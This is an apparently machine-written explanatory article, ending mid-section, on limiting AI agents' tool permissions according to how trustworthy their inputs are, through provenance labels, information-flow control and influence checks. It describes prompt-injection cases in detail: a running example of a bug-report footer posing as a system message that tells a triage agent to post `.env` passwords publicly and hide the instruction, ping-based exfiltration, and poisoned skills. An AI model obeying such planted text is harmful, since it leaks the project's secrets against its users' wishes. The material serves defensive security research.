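# Scaling an AI agent's permissions to the trustworthiness of its inputs

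## Why an agent's permissions might depend on what it has read

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and can call tools, such as functions that search the web, read a file, send an email or make a payment. Much of the text it reads comes from people its user has never met, and any of them can attempt a prompt injection, which means placing instructions in that text to make the agent do something its user did not ask for. Developers have trained models to resist such instructions, with partial success. Another approach is to assume that the model will sometimes follow them, and to limit the damage by reducing the agent's permissions once it has read something an outsider could have written. How well this works depends on whether anyone can judge an input's trustworthiness accurately enough, and on how much useful work the agent can still do with fewer permissions.

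### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that OpenAI's coding agent follows, and other agents follow much the same one. A program combines the developer's standing instructions and the user's request into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request to run a named function with particular arguments, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it returns a tool call, the program runs the function, adds the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model returns a final answer, which can take hundreds of rounds for a single request. All the text the model receives at a given step is its context.

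A model only produces text. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) points out that the application decides whether to execute a tool call the model requests, so ordinary software can apply a rule before the call takes effect. How much the rule matters depends on the tool. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes retrieval tools, which collect information, from execution tools, which change something by, for example, writing files, sending emails or running commands. Retrieval tools bring in untrusted content, meaning anything that someone other than the user or developer could have written or altered. Execution tools carry out most of the consequential actions, meaning those whose effects matter outside the conversation.

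### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, recalls coining the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, an old attack on databases. In SQL injection, a visitor types a fragment of database code into a web form, and a carelessly written site runs it as a command. Programmers can reliably prevent this by fixing the structure of the command before adding the visitor's text, so that the database treats the text as a value whatever it contains.

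Language models have no equivalent. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, writing as a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a model makes no internal distinction between data and instructions, and predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the tokens so far. Messages carry role markers such as "system", "user" and "tool", and developers train models to give some roles more weight than others. But the program joins the whole conversation into a single string before the model processes it, and the markers influence the output but don't strictly control it. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, attribute the difference to grammar, because a database can parse a query to separate code from values, while natural language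 has no such boundary.

Training still helps, but a persistent attacker can often succeed. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, in coding environments where an automated attacker adapted its attempts. The attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten, and 63.0% with a hundred. Later models may well do better on the same test, but an attacker could still make a hundred attempts by filing a hundred bug reports.

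Recent assistants still act on stray instructions. Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, gave Claude and Codex an algebra quiz with five visible questions, an optional challenge and a further problem that was invisible on the page but readable by software that extracts the text. Both assistants noticed something odd about the document and solved the hidden problem anyway. Doing so was harmless and is not evidence that either would have leaked a password, but it does show that a stranger's text changed what the assistants took their task to be. More hostile examples have been found outside such tests. Microsoft (2026) observed injection attempts in public code repositories, including one in a comment that browsers do not display, and Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that the security firm Barracuda found phishing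 emails aimed at AI assistants as well as at people.

A model that ignored every instruction in retrieved text would be less useful and still vulnerable, according to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, several universities and other companies. Agents are useful partly because they follow instructions they come across, such as the documentation for a service they have just been told to use. False data can also do harm without containing any instructions, for example by supplying the wrong value for an argument in a tool call.

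### A bug report with a hidden instruction

An example from Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) will serve throughout. A software project has an agent that triages the bug reports, or "issues", that members of the public file. The agent has four tools:

- `read_issue` fetches a report.
- `read_file` opens a file in the project, so that the agent can quote relevant code.
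- `write_file` changes a file, so that it can fix obvious typos.
- `post_comment` publishes a reply under the report, where anyone can read it.

A report arrives about a build that fails on macOS, with a plausible title, a pasted error message and a polite request for help. Below that is a paragraph made to look like a system message, which says that the user is a maintainer who has already authorised access to the project's secrets for debugging. It tells the agent to open `.env`, a file where developers commonly keep passwords and access keys, to post the contents as a reply, and not to mention the instruction there.

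A person would see an ordinary bug report with a strange footer, but the model receives both as one continuous piece of text from `read_issue`. If it follows the footer's instructions, it gets the project's passwords with `read_file` and posts them on a public page with `post_comment`, both of which it uses every day.

The scenario resembles one that researchers have demonstrated. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) describes how the security company Noma Labs used a crafted public issue to make an agent on GitHub, the code-hosting site, read a private repository and publish what it found.

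### Permissions fixed in advance

The traditional way to handle a component that might misbehave is least privilege, which means giving it only the permissions its task needs. Android, for example, keeps apps out of each other's files and has developers declare the permissions their app needs from a set the system defines. Agents have often had no such limits. According to *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025), agents by default had full access to all their tools and data at any time, even when an attacker might be steering them.

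Fixed limits would help the triage agent a good deal. A rule that `read_file` may never open `.env` stops the attack in this particular report and takes away almost nothing the agent needs. The rule does not help if the attacker asks for a different sensitive file that nobody thought to list, or asks the agent to use `write_file` to add a malicious line to the build configuration. The maintainers could remove `write_file`, but then the agent could not fix typos, even when a maintainer asks for the fix directly and no outsider wrote any of the context. Permissions chosen in advance have to be strict enough for the worst report in the queue, and the same restrictions then apply to all the agent's other work.

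*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes the difficulty to the nature of the task. An app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs. An agent's task is given in ordinary language and changes as the work goes on, so its permissions have to change too. They could depend, among other things, on what the agent has read so far. The triage agent would keep `write_file` while its context contained only text from the maintainers, and lose it when `read_issue` returned a stranger's report.

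### Biba's low-water-mark rule

This idea is about fifty years old. Ken Biba worked it out for military computers in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a study of how to protect information from improper modification, as distinct from disclosure. Biba's model has subjects, which are active things such as running programs, and objects, which are passive things such as files. Each has an integrity level. Write i(s) for the level of subject s and i(o) for the level of object o. The low-water-mark policy then consists of three rules:

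1. When s reads o, the level of s becomes min(i(s), i(o)).
2. s may modify o only if i(o) ≤ i(s).
3. s may invoke another subject t only if i(t) ≤ i(s).

A program that starts at the top level drops to the middle level when it reads a middle-level file. It can still modify files at that level but not top-level ones, and it cannot get around this limit by calling a more privileged program.

Biba proved that the protection also holds when information passes from one object to another through any chain of subjects, each of which reads an object and then writes the next. After each read, the subject's level is no higher than that of the object it read, and it can write only to objects at or below its own level. The level therefore never rises along the chain, so the last object can't have a higher level than the first. This matters for agents because they constantly turn what they read into summaries,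 notes and plans, and later steps use those in place of the original.

Under this policy, with two levels, trusted and untrusted, the triage agent starts out trusted and drops to untrusted when `read_issue` returns an untrusted report. A call to `write_file` then fails because the project's source files are trusted objects. But a public comment thread is an untrusted object, so Biba's second rule lets the agent write to it. The policy therefore stops the sabotage of the build but allows the theft of the passwords, unless the designer treats a comment posted in the project's name as a trusted object. Integrity rules protect data from corruption, and keeping it secret requires a further rule about who may read what.

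Biba acknowledged that the policy has "rather disagreeable behavior" in practice, because a subject's level can only go down. A program can lose access to files it needs by reading less trustworthy data, and the only remedy is to restart it. Under this rule, a triage agent that opened a bug report could no longer fix typos for the rest of that session. Much of the later work on agents tries to avoid this problem while keeping the protection.

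Perhaps for that reason the policy was long a minor one. Young, in the lecture notes *Modeling Integrity*, lists it as one of three policies Biba proposed and says that only strict integrity had much lasting influence. Strict integrity forbids a subject to read anything below its own level. That would be useless here because the agent's job is to read strangers' bug reports, which probably explains why designers of agents have gone back to the low-water mark. *ClawMMU* (2026), a system for protecting agents' stored memory, cites the policy as the source of its rule that derived memory takes the lowest authority of its inputs. David C reports an informal version from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, in which a model that processes information from some party has its privileges reduced to that party's.

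### The lethal trifecta

The best-known analysis of data theft from agents is Willison's. An agent is vulnerable when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world, which Willison calls the lethal trifecta. In the triage agent, `read_file` gives access to private data, `read_issue` brings in untrusted content, and `post_comment` lets the agent send data out.

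This kind of theft fails if the agent lacks access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, or a way to communicate externally. Without private data, an attacker can still hijack the agent but finds nothing worth stealing. Without untrusted content, the attacker has no way to give the agent instructions. A hijacked agent that can't communicate externally may collect every password in the project, but it can't send them to the attacker.

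The third element is harder to remove than it looks. Willison notes that a tool can carry data out if it can load an image from a web address or show the user a link to click. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on the coding agent Claude Code that used `ping`, a command for testing network connections. The agent could run `ping` without human approval, and the address lookup that `ping` performs was enough to deliver stolen keys to the attacker's server. In the triage example, `write_file` can also leak data if the project's files are public. The trifecta also doesn't cover every harm, since an agent with no private data can still sabotage a build.

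Willison advises users who combine tools themselves to avoid the combination entirely, and Meta's Rule of Two turns a similar idea into a design rule. For the triage agent, a permanent ban would mean giving up quoting code, reading reports or replying to them. Permissions that depend on the context can be less restrictive, because the three elements do harm only when they are combined in one run. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes such a policy for coding assistants. An agent that has read both untrusted and private content may not post to a public channel, but one that has worked only on public repositories, or only on private ones, can finish its task without interruption.

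### Four families of scheme

Taint tracking marks untrusted input and everything derived from it. Information-flow control labels data by integrity and confidentiality, carries the labels through the agent's work, and checks them against a policy before data or actions leave the system. Capability revocation gives the agent unforgeable grants, each for a specific operation on a specific resource, and withdraws some when the risk rises. Confidence gates estimate the trustworthiness of a proposed tool call or the information behind it, then allow the call, block it, or refer it to a human.

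These approaches overlap. Microsoft breaks information-flow control into three steps (label, propagate, check), and taint tracking is one way to propagate the labels. Costa and colleagues use it this way in FIDES, the research system behind the triage example. A taint mark doesn't block anything by itself, so a policy has to define its consequences. One option is capability revocation, which needs a trigger that a label can provide. A design can also keep the mark off the main agent by having a separate model, without tools, read the untrusted text.

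A label records where text came from, so a fixed rule based on it gives the same answer however persuasive the text is. A confidence gate instead relies on an estimated score. This lets it allow a harmless request that a strict rule would have refused, but an attacker can also try to manipulate the score. The fixed rule is only as good as the label, and somebody has to decide that a bug report is untrusted before the system can apply the rule to it.

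## Labelling inputs by where they come from

The simplest way to decide that a bug report is untrusted is to look at its source and ignore its wording. The software around the agent has a record of the `read_issue` call that returned the text, and usually of the account that filed the report, so it can attach an integrity label before the text reaches the model. The source can also determine the confidentiality label, since anyone can read a report in a public repository. Someone still has to choose how many kinds of label to have, how much text each label covers, and how to treat unlabelled text.

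### Levels or lists of writers

Costa and colleagues start with two integrity levels, trusted and untrusted. They also describe a richer scheme, in which the label is the set of users who could have written the data. A comment that only the maintainer Ana could have written is labelled {Ana}. A wiki page that Ana and Ben can both edit is labelled {Ana, Ben}, even if Ben has never edited it.

The set of possible writers keeps information that a two-level label loses, so each tool can have its own standard instead of relying on a single decision about who is trusted. If W is the set of possible writers and M is the set of people whose text the tool may act on, the call goes ahead only when W ⊆ M. `write_file` could require text from maintainers alone, while `post_comment` could accept text from anyone who had contributed code. The system therefore needs a record of who can write to each source.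 Nobody can list the possible writers of everything on the open web, so the set for web content has to include everyone, which amounts to labelling it "untrusted".

GitHub uses something in between for agents that work inside repositories. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* sets out five levels, which depend on the author's relationship to the project and on whether a maintainer has endorsed the item:

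- `merged`: changes that have reached the project's main branch.
- `approved`: content from owners, members and collaborators.
- `unapproved`: content from other contributors, including first-time ones.
- `none`: content from people with no history in the project.
- `blocked`: content from accounts the maintainers have banned.

The maintainers set a minimum level, and the software removes anything below that level before the agent sees it. They can also raise a single item to `approved`, for instance by putting a designated tag on a stranger's bug report after reading it. According to GitHub's reference documentation, merged changes get the highest level no matter who wrote them, which is reasonable only if the maintainer who accepted them read them properly.

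### How much text one label covers

A tool result often mixes text from several people with computer-generated data. Costa and colleagues allow one label for the whole result, one for each field, or anything in between, and they also label each message in the conversation. The table shows how field-by-field labels might look for a bug report and an email, if the designer trusts the maintainers and the two services involved.

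| Part | Who determines it | Integrity label |
|---|---|---|
| Report number and filing time | GitHub | trusted |
| Reporter's username | the reporter, though GitHub confirms the account | trusted for looking up the account, untrusted as text |
| Report title and body | the reporter | untrusted |
| Maintainer's comment under the report | the maintainer | trusted |
| Email sender's address | the sender, though a mail server can authenticate it | trusted for looking up the sender, untrusted as text |
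| Email subject and body | the sender | untrusted |
| Time the email arrived | the recipient's mail server | trusted |

The two split rows concern sender addresses and timestamps. Costa and colleagues suggest that a designer could trust a sender's address when mail servers authenticate it under DMARC, a standard for checking that a message comes from the domain it names, and could also trust some timestamps that the system generates itself. But DMARC shows only that the address is genuine. Its owner may still be hostile, and someone who owns a domain can put a short instruction into the address itself. Ordinary software can safely compare the address with a list of colleagues, but showing it to the model as trusted text is riskier. A timestamp that the sender's computer wrote deserves no more trust than the message body.

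If the address does belong to a colleague, the designer may decide to trust the subject and body as well. Doing so means trusting the colleague, who may have pasted in somebody else's words.

Microsoft's version of `read_issue` is coarser. It puts the title, body and author into one item with a single untrusted label. This is safe, but it gives a fact GitHub could verify, such as which account filed the report, the same label as the text the stranger wrote. Finer labels avoid that, but someone has to work out who controls each field, and a mistake, such as trusting titles because they are short, would let an attacker put instructions in a field the agent trusts. Even labelling every field separately would not separate the genuine error message from the hostile footer below it, because the same person wrote both in the same field.

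### Labels in the Model Context Protocol

Many agents use the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting agents to servers that offer tools. GitHub runs a server that lets agents read files and bug reports. Such a server is a good place to attach labels, because it can check whether a repository is private before the text reaches the agent.

Microsoft worked with GitHub to add labels to this server as an optional feature. The labels go in `_meta`, a field the protocol reserves for extra information. Each label has a path to the data it covers, so a sender can label a whole message and label one field differently. In Microsoft's example, a request to post in a Teams channel is untrusted and public overall, but the text to be posted is trusted and only two named people may read it. GitHub's server uses the simplest form, with one label for each tool result.

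In Microsoft's summary, the server labels files and issues from public repositories as public and untrusted, and those from private repositories as private and trusted. The server's code is stricter about issues. According to pkg.go.dev's *ifc* (2026), the documentation for the package that defines these labels, a list of issues is always untrusted, even in a private repository, because an attacker could control what the issues contain. The package labels a private repository's files as trusted because only collaborators can change them, and a public repository's files as untrusted because anyone may have written them through a pull request, a proposed change that a maintainer can accept.

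GitHub's integrity filter, by contrast, places everything in a private repository, including issues, at `approved` or above, and it gives accepted changes in a public repository its highest level. A file on a public project's main branch is therefore untrusted according to GitHub's server but has the highest trust level in the filter. Both labels are defensible, because the server's depends on who could have written the file and the filter's depends on whether a maintainer accepted it. But a developer who assumes "untrusted" means the same thing in both products will set the wrong permissions.

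The labels have no effect unless the agent's software checks them. Software that doesn't check them works as before, so the feature is easy to introduce, but many users get no protection from it. Microsoft has released a gateway that sits between the agent and servers that supply no labels, and adds them. Someone must first describe the structure of each tool's output, write a function that computes its label, and write or choose a policy for it.

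### Inferring labels from tool annotations

A cheaper source of labels already exists. Servers can annotate each tool with four yes-or-no hints, which a post from the project, Model Context Protocol (2026), explains:

- `readOnlyHint`: the tool changes nothing.
- `destructiveHint`: its changes may destroy something, as opposed to only adding to it.
- `idempotentHint`: repeating a call with the same arguments is safe.
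- `openWorldHint`: the tool deals with outside parties.

Microsoft proposes labelling results from open-world tools as untrusted and results from tools that require a login as private. It also proposes assuming that anything in the request may reappear in the result.

Annotations are optional, and many servers omit them. Under the protocol's defaults, clients are supposed to treat a tool without annotations as open-world, so its results would be untrusted under Microsoft's rule. Clients vary in how strictly they follow these defaults.

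The larger problem is that the server's operator writes the hints. An operator can mark a tool as read-only even if it deletes files, so the specification tells clients to distrust annotations unless they trust the server. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked during the original review how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust. For integrity labels, there seems to be little risk in believing a server that declares its tool open-world, though believing a denial could do a lot of harm.

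Even when a developer sets the hint honestly, it is a crude guide, because it describes the tool rather than the particular text the tool returns. `read_issue` is open-world whether a stranger or a maintainer filed the report. Depending on the installation, "outside" can also mean anything beyond the machine or anything beyond the company network. The developer of a mail tool might regard the company's mailbox as a closed system, although strangers write to it every day. Microsoft's login rule can err in the other direction by marking public web pages as private when they come from a search service that requires an account.

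Some of this could change. In March 2026, a group with participants from Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies was forming to consider new annotations. Its agenda included whether to attach them to a tool's responses as well as its definition, which would let a server distinguish the stranger's report from the maintainer's.

### When nobody supplied a label

The default label matters because developers may forget to label a tool. When Microsoft announced its labelling feature in May 2026 as part of Agent Framework, a software library for building agents, the framework treated unlabelled tools as trusted and public. If the triage agent's developer had forgotten to label `read_issue`, the hostile report would have entered the context as trusted text, and the rule protecting `write_file` would not have blocked the call.

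The announcement asked developers whether a stricter default would suit them, and Microsoft's documentation for the framework now describes one that treats a tool result without a label as untrusted and public. This is safer for integrity, but the agent will now needlessly lose some of its permissions when it uses an unlabelled internal tool.

The new default does not cover separate items of content, which still count as trusted when unlabelled because the developer is assumed to have supplied them. The default confidentiality label, "public", is also the most permissive. If the developer forgot to label `read_file`, the passwords in `.env` would be marked public, and the confidentiality check on `post_comment` would let them through.

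The documentation describes another fallback, in which a tool's result takes the combined label of its inputs. This suits a tool that summarises text it is given, but it would be wrong for one that fetches web pages, because a trusted address can lead to an untrusted page. The developer is supposed to declare tools that fetch pages as untrusted sources.

Saved conversations pose a similar problem, because an agent may reload text after the record of its origin has been lost. Releasebot's *Agent Framework Updates & Release Notes* (2026) records that a November 2026 version of the framework classifies reloaded history conservatively when it has no provenance mark. That version also lets an application supply its own function for labelling messages that other components add to the prompt.

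### Outsiders' text from trusted sources

A label based on a text's immediate source can be wrong if the text was copied from somewhere less trustworthy. Suppose a company's support staff copy customers' emails into issues in a private repository. Only employees can post there, so a rule that labels everything in private repositories as trusted will apply that label to the customers' words too. GitHub's server avoids this mistake by labelling all issues as untrusted, but it would still label a file in the same repository as trusted if the file contained a copied email or code from another project.

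User messages have the same weakness. Costa and colleagues label the developer's and user's messages trusted and public by default, but allow other labels where appropriate. Under that default, a stranger's bug report becomes trusted text when a maintainer pastes it into the chat and asks for a summary. Agent software can cause a similar error without any action by the user. Li, Cui and colleagues (2026) found in *What's in Your Agent's Context?* that all twelve agent programs they examined could present outside content to the model in a more privileged role, such as that of a user's message.

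GitHub Next acknowledges that if an attacker takes over a maintainer's account, the filter will mark the attacker's comments `approved`. GitHub Next relies on other defences, such as a network firewall and limits on what the agent can output, to contain the damage.

### Tool descriptions and skills

Text can also reach the model before the agent has read anything for its task. The program gives the model a description of each available tool, and many agents load skills, which are reusable instruction files for particular jobs. People often install tools and skills from public collections. Costa and colleagues assume that tool descriptions are trusted. Their formal model allows a label on the list of tools, but their planners always set it to trusted and public.

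That assumption fails if an attacker wrote the description. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem "trust inversion". A human or automated reviewer reads a skill's specification to decide whether to admit the skill, and the agent later follows the same specification as an instruction. An attacker who writes the specification therefore supplies both the instructions under review and the evidence for approving them.

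Their example is a skill for sending email. Its code always calls `send_email(body)`, and the model writes the body by following the skill's written specification. A harmless specification uses a fixed template, while a malicious one includes an instruction to copy in a password from the model's context. The code and the interface are identical in both cases, so inspecting them cannot distinguish the two skills.

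Li and colleagues turn this into a theorem about what a review can justify. If a review gives the same verdict to a safe skill and to one that an attacker can cause to leak, no sound rule based on that verdict can exempt either skill's calls from checking. The theorem leaves open whether a given review can tell the two apart. Someone reading the specification will notice a blunt request for a password, but may miss the same request in subtler wording. Li and colleagues conclude that the decisive check has to come just before each tool call, when the actual arguments are known.

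A designer could instead label every tool description by its author, like any other text. But the model receives the descriptions at every step, so a single tool from an unknown author would make the context untrusted from the start. Treating that tool as trusted would preserve the agent's permissions, but whoever installs it would then in effect be vouching for its author.

### Accurate strangers and mistaken colleagues

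Provenance does not show whether a text is true or harmless. The macOS bug report would be equally untrusted without its footer, and most strangers who report build failures want the build to work. A triage agent has to read such reports, so GitHub's example of a maintenance agent lowers the minimum level from `approved` to `unapproved`, which admits issues from contributors who are not project members. Even that setting removes reports from people with no prior relationship to the project, who may well be the first to hit a bug. Lowering the minimum to `none` admits those reports too, and GitHub advises reviewing such an agent's output before applying it.

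Trusted text can contain ordinary mistakes. A maintainer's build notes may name a compiler setting that stopped working two versions ago. If the triage agent copies that setting into a fix, every integrity check will pass, but the build will fail. A stranger's report pointing out the mistake would be labelled untrusted.

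## Tracking how untrusted text influences later actions

An agent may act several steps after reading the text that prompted the action. The triage agent reads a stranger's report, summarises it, makes a plan from the summary, and then calls a tool with arguments that may share no words with the report. The label on the report is therefore useful only if there is a rule for which of these later texts and calls inherit it. The safest rule passes the label on to everything the model produces afterwards, but it soon marks nearly all the agent's work as untrusted. Several groups have tried to label less by estimating which inputs actually influenced the model's output.

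### Combining labels

Costa and colleagues require the labels to form a lattice. For their purposes, this means the labels have an order, written ⊑, where a ⊑ b means b is at least as restrictive as a. It also means any two labels have a join, written ⊔, which is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. Data derived from two sources takes the join of their labels.

With two integrity levels, trusted ⊑ untrusted, so trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted. This matches Biba's rule of taking the minimum, because the lattice reverses Biba's order. It ranks levels by restriction instead of trust, so the least trusted level is the highest.

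When an integrity label is a set of possible writers, the join of two labels is their union. For example, a summary of Ana's comment and a page that only Ben can edit could contain words from either of them, so its label is {Ana, Ben}. Confidentiality labels that list permitted readers are joined by intersection, because only people who could read both sources should see the summary.

Microsoft gives an example of the intersection that involves no attacker. Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. One, from Priya, previews the quarterly sales figures, and another is from Marco, who isn't yet allowed to see them. The permitted readers are {Alex, Priya} for Priya's email and {Alex, Marco} for Marco's. Once the agent has read both, anything it writes has the label {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so it must ask before replying to Marco. If Priya had copied Marco on her email,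 the label would be {Alex, Marco} and the agent could reply without asking.

A system can track integrity and confidentiality together by using pairs such as (untrusted, private) and joining each half separately.

### The conservative rule

Nobody can yet say precisely how information from one part of a prompt passes through a language model to its output. Costa and colleagues therefore assume that everything the model has read may have influenced everything it writes. The program that runs the agent keeps one label for the whole context and proceeds as follows:

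1. The context starts with the label of the developer's instructions and the user's request, normally (trusted, public).
2. When a new message arrives, such as a tool result, the program joins its label to the context label.
3. Whatever the model produces takes the context label. If the model requests a tool call, the label covers both the choice of tool and every argument.
4. The program checks the call's labels against a policy before running it.
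5. The result takes the join of the call's label, its arguments' labels and the labels of any stored data the tool may have read. Anything the tool writes to storage takes the same label.

An experimental feature of GitHub's Copilot command-line agent works similarly. It updates a context label after each tool result and attaches the label to each later call.

The table follows the rule through the hostile bug report, assuming that the maintainers have labelled `.env` as trusted and private.

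| Event | Label of the new item | Context label afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A maintainer asks for new reports to be triaged | (trusted, public) | (trusted, public) |
| The agent calls `read_issue` | (trusted, public) | (trusted, public) |
| The report arrives | (untrusted, public) | (untrusted, public) |
| The agent calls `read_file` on `.env` | (untrusted, public) | (untrusted, public) |
| The passwords arrive | (untrusted, private) | (untrusted, private) |
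| The agent asks to call `post_comment` with the passwords | (untrusted, private) | (untrusted, private) |

A policy that bars such contexts from public channels blocks the last call. The passwords are labeled untrusted even though the maintainers wrote the file, because a stranger's text may have determined which file the agent opened.

### Explicit and implicit flows

In an explicit flow, content from the input ends up in the output, perhaps reworded, as when the agent posts a password. In an implicit flow, the content only affects what the agent does. Suppose the software stores two prepared public replies outside the context, and the agent reads a private file before choosing which one to post. Neither reply contains a secret, so a check on the arguments would allow both. But anyone who knows how the agent chooses can learn something about the file from which one it posts.

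Costa and colleagues show that their system can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. The definition treats any sequence of steps the agent might carry out as a function g that turns one state of the stored data into another. It requires that if two states d₁ and d₂ agree on all public data, then g(d₁) and g(d₂) do too. The steps therefore can't copy a secret into public data. Explicit secrecy covers only explicit flows like this. Because the definition holds the sequence of steps fixed, it doesn't cover what an observer could infer from which sequence the agent chose. It also doesn't cover clues such as timing and the size of network messages.

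Non-interference is stronger than explicit secrecy. It forbids secrets from affecting public results at all, even through the choice of steps. Costa and colleagues reject it as too restrictive because, in effect, an agent that had called any tool that might read secrets could no longer call any tool that might write somewhere public. A triage agent that had opened one private file could not post "thanks for the report", since its decision to post might have depended on the file. Explicit secrecy is a compromise that web browsers and TaintDroid, a system for tracking private data on Android phones, also adopted. Costa and colleagues think explicit secrecy, combined with rules that forbid particular actions, is enough to stop most practical injection attacks.

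Integrity tracking should include the agent's choice of tool, since an injection often works by changing that choice. The conservative rule does this by giving the choice the context label, even if none of the attacker's words appear in the arguments.

### Label creep

Like a program's level under Biba's policy, the context label can only become more restrictive. If a maintainer types "now fix the typo in the README" after the agent has read the report, the call to `write_file` is untrusted, even though the report didn't influence it. Similarly, once Alex's agent has opened Marco's email, it can't reply to Priya about Priya's own figures, because Priya is not in {Alex}. This problem is known as label creep. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls it label explosion and points out that tracking labels is pointless once every piece of data carries all of them.

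For a single call to a model, the conservative rule is usually right. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined prompts that open-source programs build by filling a template with values such as a user's question or a retrieved document. Only 12–14% of those values had no visible effect on the output. Agents are probably worse affected, since the program sends the whole context to the model at every round, and a report from the second round is still part of the input in the two-hundredth.

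### Regenerating an answer without the untrusted text

One way to remove a label safely is to produce the output again without the text that caused it. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, do this in four steps:

1. Run the model on the full context C and keep its answer y.
2. Pick a less restrictive label and drop every document whose label does not fit under it, which leaves a smaller context C′.
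3. Calculate how likely the model would have been to give the answer y from C′ alone. Accept C′ if U(y, C) − U(y, C′) ≤ λ, where λ is a chosen tolerance and U is a score that rises with the probability the model assigns to the words of y.
4. Run the model again on C′, and return the new answer with the less restrictive label.

With only trusted and untrusted labels, one comparison is enough. With many labels, the search starts from the label of the full context and moves to less restrictive ones as long as the score does not drop much.

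The comparison in step 3 is only an estimate, and a prompt injection might distort it. But the returned answer comes from a run in which the model never saw the excluded documents, so its content can't depend on them. If the estimate is wrong, the new answer may be worse than the original, but its label is still correct. An attacker can keep the answer untrusted, because an injection that changes y will probably make the comparison fail.

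Siddiqui and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2, a model family from 2023. In an artificial test with 14 documents per question, which allows 2¹⁴ possible combinations, the method identified the exact sets of documents for 85.9% of questions. Asking the model which documents it had used was far less accurate, at 12.7% for the larger version and 1.6% for the smaller. The method did less well on questions about pairs of reliable and unreliable news articles, where it found a better label in 57% of the cases that had one with the smaller model and 39% with the larger. They also report that the method produced a more permissive label than the baseline in over 85% of cases in an agent setting, but that dataset had only 40 conversations, and a better label was possible in just 20 of them.

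The method works for the README request because the model can produce the same edit without the bug report. It can't help when the maintainer asks for a reply to the report, because the model can't write an adequate reply without seeing it.

### Checking whether a tool call depends on the untrusted text

Another approach keeps the original output but tests what caused it. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, run the agent a second time whenever it proposes a tool call:

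1. A model rewrites everything the tools have returned so that it keeps the facts but sounds less like an instruction. It turns structured text such as code for a function call into plain prose, and turns "you should send the report" into "the text states that the report should be sent". A stronger setting also weakens arguments of the form "because X, you must do Y".
2. The agent chooses its next step again from the rewritten results. Its earlier actions stay as they were, so that small differences between the two runs can't accumulate.
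3. The program compares the two choices. It blocks the original call if the second run requested no call to the same tool, and allows it if the second run requested the same tool with the same arguments. If only the arguments differ, another model decides whether the original call still fits the user's task.

With the hostile bug report, the second run would receive a statement that the report's author wants the contents of `.env` posted. The agent would probably not open that file. It might open the build configuration instead, and the judging model would then have to judge `.env` a poor substitute. The second run is only a check, so if the call passes, the agent continues to work from the original text. When He and colleagues instead had the agent act on the rewritten text, it completed 62% of tasks when there was no attack, compared with 71% under the normal design.

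In tests on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office, chat, travel and banking tasks, no injection attack succeeded against the defence on any of four models. The attacks used four templates from earlier work. But the weakest level of rewriting let through 12% of attacks in one comparison. Most of the models completed about as many tasks as without the defence, but Llama 3.3's completion rate on long travel tasks fell by about 20 percentage points because its two runs often differed for harmless reasons. The defence raised average running time from 11 to 32 seconds with Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 14 to 41 seconds with Llama.

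He and colleagues then ran an adaptive attack, in which a program that knew how the defence worked had up to 200 attempts at each of 61 cases. It succeeded in 4 cases against Gemini (6.6%) and 6 against Llama (9.8%). The other defences they tested on Gemini failed in 30% to 82% of cases. AttriGuard is clearly more robust, but He and colleagues acknowledge that it offers no guarantee. They also exclude tasks in which the user leaves a decision to the untrusted text, such as "complete the to-do list in this file". An attacker who can edit the list can add an item, and comparing runs will not reveal the change.

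*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar test in NeuroTaint, a tool that examines the log after a run has finished. NeuroTaint builds a graph of how text from each source moved through tool calls and memory. For each consequential action, it searches the arguments for words or meanings that match an untrusted source. If it finds none, it removes or replaces the source text and estimates whether the agent would still have taken the action. In one of the paper's examples, a poisoned search result contains an instruction to submit the agent's findings to an outside address before doing anything else. The submission need not contain any of the poisoned text, but the agent would not have sent it if the search result had been neutral.

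On 400 scenarios from 20 agent frameworks, NeuroTaint detected 93.5% of the flows from an untrusted source to a consequential action. About 8% of its alarms were false. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed flows and false alarms, was 0.928, compared with 0.522 for FIDES, the system built by Costa and colleagues.

That gap is probably weak evidence about which system would stop more attacks. Cai and colleagues wrote the benchmark, and it measures how well a system traces flows from particular sources to particular actions. They count the poisoned search result as a miss for FIDES, which they describe as matching known paths between tools. But the conservative rule would label the redirected call untrusted because the search result was in the context, and a policy could then block it. By design, the rule would also label many harmless calls untrusted. NeuroTaint has the advantage of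 showing an investigator which source mattered, though only after the agent has acted.

### Estimating influence from the model's attention

Testing a text's influence by removing it and running the agent again takes time and can give the wrong answer. If the same sentence appears twice in a prompt, deleting either copy alone leaves the output unchanged, even though the sentence may have determined it. Sightline, the tool built by Xu and colleagues, instead measures attention, the mechanism a language model uses to draw on earlier words as it produces each new one.

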